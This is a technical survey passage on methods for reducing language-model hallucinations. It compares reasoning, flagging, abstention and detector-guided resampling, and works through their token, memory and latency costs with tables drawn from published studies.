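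Reasoning before answering looks more promising for facts. Calderon and colleagues found that it recovered 40 to 65% of the facts that models designed for reasoning had stored but could not recall directly, compared with only 5 to 20% of those the models had apparently not stored. Reasoning also raised the share of correct answers to the same question, so the gain doesn't seem to come from more varied answers. A system could therefore switch on reasoning when all its candidates fail. If the model never stored the fact, reasoning will often produce another guess, and Calderon and colleagues warn that relying on such answers may encourage hallucination.

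### Marking doubtful text

A system can also leave the text as it is and mark the parts that the detector flags. This keeps clean statements that the detector flags by mistake, but the reader has to check the marked parts.

Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, built a detector suited to this, which flags invented names, dates and citations while the model writes. In long answers from Llama-3.3-70B, their best version caught 72% of hallucinated items when set to a threshold that wrongly flagged 10% of the accurate ones.

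Suppose an answer contains 100 names and dates, 20 of them hallucinated. The detector would mark about 14 of the hallucinated items and miss the other six. It would also mark about eight of the correct items, so about a third of its marks would be false alarms. The detector is built to find invented items, so it may also miss a false connection between two real people.

Correcting the text automatically would spare the reader this work, but the system in *Features as Rewards* failed to properly handle 42% of the remaining hallucinations it caught.

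### Declining to answer

Obeso and colleagues also tested abstention on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. Their system stopped the answer as soon as any token's hallucination score passed 0.5 and replaced it with a statement such as "I don't know". The table shows results with and without this rule. The last two columns give the number of answers per 100 questions, calculated from the published rates.

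| Model | Questions attempted, % | Accuracy on attempted questions, % | Correct answers | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 76.1 → 19.1 | 27.9 → 50.4 | 21.2 → 9.6 | 54.9 → 9.5 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 29.5 → 7.6 | 18.6 → 37.6 | 5.5 → 2.9 | 24.0 → 4.7 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 59.8 → 9.2 | 9.1 → 23.2 | 5.4 → 2.1 | 54.4 → 7.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 10.1 → 2.2 | 19.7 → 48.8 | 2.0 → 1.1 | 8.1 → 1.1 |
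| Qwen-2.5-7B | 79.4 → 11.2 | 5.5 → 11.3 | 4.4 → 1.3 | 75.0 → 9.9 |

Accuracy on attempted questions at least roughly doubled for every model, but the systems discarded 46 to 71% of the correct answers. Obeso and colleagues consider this loss too high for practical use, since people expect a system to be helpful as well as accurate.

Whether abstaining is worthwhile depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. For Llama-3.3-70B, abstaining removed about 45 wrong answers and 12 correct ones per 100 questions. If a correct answer earns one point and "I don't know" earns none, abstaining raises the total score whenever a wrong answer loses more than about a quarter of a point. It would suit someone checking a drug dose, but might not suit someone looking for ideas to verify later. Abstaining made the model less misleading but not reliable, since half of the remaining answers were still wrong.

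SimpleQA also makes abstention look like a bigger loss than it would be in a longer text, where a system could drop one doubtful sentence and keep the rest. The test didn't allow resampling before abstaining. Resampling would recover some correct answers that the detector wrongly flagged, but it would also give wrong answers more chances to pass. On questions the model always gets wrong, it could only make the system more likely to give a wrong answer instead of abstaining.

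## What the extra sampling costs

The main Lookback Lens experiment samples eight candidates of eight tokens each per round, so a 96-token summary takes 12 rounds. In each round the model samples 64 tokens and the system keeps eight, so the model samples 768 tokens in total. That is eight times the work of writing the summary once, but it doesn't have to take eight times as long.

### Tokens, waiting time and memory

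Each token depends on the ones before it, so a 96-token text needs at least 96 sequential steps. The eight candidates don't depend on one another, so a single step can add a token to each.

Sampling candidates together adds little time when the graphics processor (GPU) has spare capacity, because it spends most of each step reading the model's parameters from memory. LLaMA-2-7B has about 14 GB of parameters at two bytes each, and a GPU can apply them to eight candidates almost as quickly as to one. On a busy server, other users' requests fill the spare capacity, so generating the seven discarded candidates takes nearly as much computing capacity as serving seven more users.

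The table compares several ways of writing the 96-token summary. The triggered rows assume that the detector flags 20% of chunks and that the system then draws seven more candidates.

| Method | Tokens sampled | Steps in sequence |
|---|---|---|
| No guidance | 96 | 96 |
| Always-on, eight candidates in parallel | 768 | 96 |
| Always-on, one candidate after another | 768 | 768 |
| Best of eight complete summaries, in parallel | 768 | 96 |
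| Triggered, extra draws in parallel | 230 | 115 |
| Triggered, extra draws one after another | 230 | 230 |

The extra sampling also uses memory. For each token it has read or written, a model stores two lists of numbers per attention head, called keys and values, so that it doesn't have to process the whole text again at every step. This KV cache takes about 0.5 MB per token in LLaMA-2-7B, or 0.21 GB for a 400-token prompt. The candidates all share the same prompt and opening text, so the system can keep one copy of the cache for that part and store only the new tokens' keys and values separately. For eight candidates, this adds about 0.03 GB, whereas eight separate copies of the prompt's cache would take 1.7 GB in total.

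After each round, the system keeps the winner's keys and values and deletes the rest. If it cleared the whole cache instead, the model would have to process the prompt and the text so far 12 times, about 5,300 tokens in all. Wu and colleagues point out that REVERSE can also reuse the cache when it goes back to an earlier phrase. The hint it adds to the prompt comes before the answer, so the model can reuse the cached image and question but has to process the answer so far again.

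Guided decoding also delays the text, since the system can't show any part of a chunk until it has chosen a candidate. At 20 milliseconds per token, the speed Chang and colleagues measured for ordinary greedy decoding with Llama-2-7B, an eight-token chunk takes about 0.16 seconds and a 25-token sentence takes half a second. When chunks are sentences, the system also has to wait for the longest candidate to finish. REVERSE may go back to the last punctuation mark, so it must either hold back everything after that mark, which lengthens the delay, or risk deleting words the reader has already seen.

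### What an alarm costs

For triggered resampling, let f be the share of chunks that the detector flags and r the average number of extra draws per flagged chunk. Compared with unguided writing, the number of tokens sampled grows by this factor:

cost factor = 1 + f × r

With f = 0.2 and r = 7, the factor is 2.4, compared with 8 for always-on resampling with eight candidates. However, triggered resampling can make the reader wait longer. If the system checks each new draw before starting the next, the summary takes 230 steps, more than twice as many as always-on resampling with parallel candidates.

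A few chunks that never pass the detector can account for much of the sampling. The detector in the earlier example accepted 73 of 100 chunks. If every retry also had a 73% chance of passing, the average number of retries per flagged chunk, r, would be about 1.4, and total sampling would also increase by a factor of about 1.4. If one flagged chunk in ten never passed and used up 50 attempts, r would rise to about 6.2 and the factor to 2.7.

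Wu and colleagues report that REVERSE went back at least once in 63% of 1,004 image captions. The fraction of phrases flagged, f, is lower because a caption contains many phrases. It would be about 9% if each caption had ten phrases and the alarms were independent. In the captions without an alarm, 5.1% of the mentioned objects were hallucinated, compared with an average of 7.2%, so the captions that needed no resampling tended to be the better ones. Wu and colleagues describe the overhead as minimal but give neither running times nor the average number of retries.

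In Monitoring Decoding, the system rebuilt between 10% and 39% of tokens, depending on the model and the benchmark. Task difficulty alone doesn't explain the rate, since Llama-3's was highest on NQ-Open, at 35%, while Llama-2's was lowest there, at 16%.

### The detector's share of the work

A linear classifier on attention weights takes very little computation. The Lookback Lens needs a few million arithmetic operations for each candidate, while sampling that candidate from a 7-billion-parameter model takes about 110 billion, at roughly two operations per parameter per token. Chuang and colleagues call the classifier's running time negligible and attribute the extra time to the sampling.

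The Vectara entailment model has only 86 million parameters, but it must reread the source text with every candidate. This takes about 70 billion operations per candidate with a 400-token article, and about 170 billion with a 1,000-token article, more than the sampling itself. Its share of the running time is smaller than its share of the operations, because a model can read many tokens in parallel but has to write them one by one.

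With a 70-billion-parameter reference model, checking the 96-token summary takes as much arithmetic as sampling 960 tokens from the 7-billion-parameter writing model, so the checks alone take more arithmetic than sampling eight candidates per chunk. The reference model also needs about 140 GB for its parameters at two bytes each, ten times as much as the writing model.

Drafting complete text for a detector to score can also take a lot of computation. If a system drafts the rest of a 96-token summary for each candidate token, it writes about 4,600 tokens even with only one candidate per position.

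REVERSE needs no separate detector during decoding, but the model must be trained for it beforehand. Wu and colleagues trained their version of LLaVA-v1.5 for 24 hours on eight A100 GPUs, and LLaVA-MORE for 36 hours.

### Getting attention weights out of fast software

The Lookback Lens needs attention weights that fast software doesn't normally keep. Hugging Face's *Attention backends*, which documents the library that Chuang and colleagues used, explains that basic attention builds the full table of weights between tokens in memory, while the optimized versions rearrange the calculation to avoid this. According to Hugging Face's *Add support for sdpa (#28802)*, which covers one of the faster versions at an earlier stage, requesting the weights makes the library fall back on the slower basic method.

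For a layer with 32 heads, *FlashAttention with Statistics* (Volodichev, Savichev and colleagues, 2026) puts the size of the full table at about 1 GB for a text of 4,000 tokens and tens of gigabytes for 16,000 to 32,000 tokens.

The Lookback Lens doesn't use most of that table, because it needs weights only for the tokens that the model writes. A system could therefore read the article with a fast method and switch to the basic one for writing, when each head produces a single row of weights per step instead of a full table. Hugging Face's library allows this switch without reloading the model.

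Volodichev and colleagues found a way to avoid storing even that row. The lookback ratio depends on only one number per head, the share of its weight that falls on the prompt:

share on prompt = sum of e^s over prompt tokens / sum of e^s over all tokens so far

Here s is the raw score that a head gives a token before the scores become weights. FlashAttention goes through the earlier tokens in blocks and already keeps a running total for the denominator of this fraction. The modified version also keeps one for the numerator, so it never has to store the separate weights.

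The team built this into software that computes the inputs of five detectors at once, including the Lookback Lens. On an H100 GPU, the software added 16% to Qwen3-8B's processing time for a text of 2,000 tokens and 1.4% for one of 35,000 tokens. The Lookback Lens alone should add less time, because some of the other detectors need a second pass over the scores. In a test on one long example with 785 response tokens, the standard method added 501 milliseconds and 2.1 GB of memory, while the new method added 53 milliseconds and 23 MB.

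These measurements are for finished answers, which the model reads in one pass. Live decoding calls the software again for every token, and the team found that a fixed overhead per call dominates for short texts, so the relative overhead could be higher during decoding. The decoder could avoid this by sampling the eight candidates normally and then having the model read them all in one extra pass per round. For the 96-token summary, that would add 12 passes to the 96 steps. It would also give the detector the attention weights from the step after each chunk's last token, which the original Lookback Lens score leaves out.

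### Reported running times

Chuang and colleagues report that guided decoding took about 20 to 30 seconds per example with the 7B model and 40 to 60 seconds with the 13B model, on A6000 and V100 GPUs. They give no time for greedy decoding, so the slowdown is unknown. Wang and colleagues measured a similar time for Lookback Lens decoding with a 7B model, 18.93 seconds per XSum summary, but they also give no time for greedy decoding.

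At the greedy speed from Monitoring Decoding, 20 milliseconds per token, a 96-token summary would take roughly two seconds if the candidates run fully in parallel and 15 seconds if they run one after another. The reported times are closer to 15 seconds or above it. This suggests that the research code gained little from parallel sampling, or that extracting the attention weights slowed it down, though older GPUs and longer texts could also explain part of the gap.

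Chang and colleagues give the most complete timings. They ran Llama-2-7B on closed-book TriviaQA questions and compared their system with four methods that sample or revise complete answers.

| Method | Milliseconds per token | Compared with greedy | Reported tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 19.94 | 1.0 | 50.68 |
| Monitoring Decoding | 113.78 | 5.7 | 18.99 |
| Self-Refine | 182.59 | 9.2 | 5.47 |
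| Integrative Decoding | 183.13 | 9.2 | 5.46 |
| Universal Self-Consistency | 245.76 | 12.3 | 4.06 |
| Fine-Grained Self-Consistency | 316.72 | 15.9 | 3.15 |

The latency and throughput figures for Monitoring Decoding contradict each other. At 113.78 milliseconds per token, a system generates 8.8 tokens per second, but the table lists 18.99. In every other row, the two columns agree to within about 1%. If 18.99 is correct, Monitoring Decoding took only about 2.7 times as long per token as greedy decoding.

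The comparison also puts the other methods at a disadvantage. Chang and colleagues sampled eight answers for the timings but four for the accuracy results. With four samples, the other methods would presumably have run faster, and some might have matched Monitoring Decoding's speed.

Most of the slowdown probably comes from the reference model. On TriviaQA, the system rebuilt 27% of Llama-2's tokens. Rebuilding a three-token chunk means running the small model on about five more tokens, so resampling increases the small model's work by roughly 45%, far less than the reported slowdown. The hardware is also unclear. Chang and colleagues name a single GPU with 80 GB of memory, which can't hold the 70-billion-parameter reference model at two bytes per parameter. They must have compressed the model or kept part of it off the GPU, and either would affect the timings.

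### Stopping at a good candidate

The simplest way to save work is to stop drawing once a candidate is good enough. The threshold that Kalayci and colleagues use for complete answers comes from a classic problem in economics, in which a person pays to open boxes with unknown prizes and may keep only the best one. When the distribution of scores is known, the best rule is to stop at the first score above t, where t satisfies:

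average of max(score − t, 0) = cost of one more draw

The left side is the average amount by which a new draw's score would exceed t, counting draws below t as zero. If scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and each draw carries a penalty of 0.02, t is 0.8 and the system needs five draws on average. If the penalty is 0.005, t rises to 0.9 and the system needs ten draws on average.

In practice the distribution is unknown and differs between prompts, so the algorithm first draws a minimum number of answers, then fits a curve to the scores above the median and updates the threshold after every draw. Kalayci and colleagues tested it on 200 prompts with four language models and two reward models. The 15 to 35% saving mentioned earlier was largest at the highest quality targets. When both methods used the same average number of draws, the adaptive algorithm found the better answer in more than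 54% of comparisons in most of the cost settings.

These savings may not carry over to chunks. With eight candidates, only four scores fall above the median to fit a curve to. Calculating the threshold takes up to 10 milliseconds, which is trivial compared with the time needed to write a complete answer but about 6% of the time needed to write an eight-token chunk. The rule also draws candidates one at a time, so an average of five draws would take 40 steps per chunk, compared with eight steps for eight parallel candidates.

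A compromise is to draw four candidates in parallel and another four only if none of the first four is good enough. If the first four suffice 70% of the time, the system draws an average of 5.2 candidates per chunk, 35% fewer than eight, but takes 30% more steps. The effect on hallucinations would depend on the detector and the threshold.

### Dropping weak candidates early

A system can also score candidates before they are complete and continue only the promising ones. With eight candidates of eight tokens each, dropping the worst four halfway through reduces the tokens sampled per round from 64 to 48, or by 25%. Dropping the worst six reduces them by 37.5%. Neither makes the reader wait longer, because the surviving candidates still need eight steps.

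Removing candidates after four tokens is risky because the detector has less text to judge. The Lookback Lens worked much less well on XSum with four-token chunks than with eight-token ones, so an early decision could remove the candidate that would have won. It would also miss errors in the second half of the chunk, although the final scores could still catch those.

Monitoring Decoding drops weak candidates when it rebuilds a chunk, keeping two paths after each token. With two options per token, this saves little computation, since the small model processes about five partial texts instead of the seven a full search would need. With six options, it still processes about five, but a full search would need 43. Chang and colleagues don't report how a full search would perform, so the loss of quality from dropping paths is unknown. Kalayci and colleagues cite speculative rejection, a related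 method for complete answers, but don't test it.

### Editing attention instead of drawing more candidates

Chuang and colleagues suggested that changing a model's attention directly might be faster than sampling many candidates. Wang and colleagues tried this in GAME, which uses the same kind of classifier on lookback ratios but applies it differently:

1. Write a chunk of eight tokens with greedy decoding and score it. If the score is above a threshold, keep the chunk.
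2. Otherwise, work out for each attention head whether more attention to the source would raise or lower the score.
3. Write the chunk again while shifting each head's attention in the direction that raises the score. Leave heads with little influence unchanged.
4. Score the new chunk. If no attempt passes within the limit, keep the one with the highest score.

The edit changes the raw scores before they become attention weights:

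new weights = softmax(s + η × Δ × b)

Softmax turns raw scores into weights that add up to 1. The setting η controls the strength of the edit, and Δ is 1, 0 or −1 for each head. The list b contains 1/i for the token in position i. Because the classifier is linear, the direction for a head is the sign of its learned weight. The edit therefore either leaves a given head alone or pushes it the same way whatever error the detector has found.

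The reason this choice of b works is not obvious. At η = 1, a positive head's weight on the first token is multiplied by 2.7 before rescaling and its weight on the tenth by 1.1, while its weight on the 400th barely changes. The edit therefore acts mainly on the opening of the prompt, which usually contains instructions, rather than on the passage that would correct the error. Yet on XSum it got 59.0% correct, compared with 54.3% for an equal boost to all source tokens.

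GAME took 2.69 seconds per XSum summary, about a seventh of the 18.93 seconds for Lookback Lens decoding. It scored 0.7 points higher than Lookback Lens on XSum and 1.0 point lower on Natural Questions, but both differences are well within the sampling error for 1,000 examples.

The edit needs careful tuning. On Natural Questions, edit strengths above 2 produced nonsensical text. A detection threshold below 0.7 gave the same results as no editing, while a very high threshold made the system rewrite good chunks and lowered accuracy. The benefit also varied between models. On XSum, GAME improved Llama-2-7B by 10 points but Phi-3-mini by only 1.9.

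The sevenfold saving comes partly from GAME rewriting only flagged chunks, while the Lookback Lens draws eight candidates for every chunk. Any triggered system could get some of this saving without GAME's edit. With f = 0.2 and r = 7, for example, triggered resampling samples 70% fewer tokens than always-on resampling. Wang and colleagues don't report how many chunks GAME rewrote or how it compares with ordinary resampling of the same flagged chunks.
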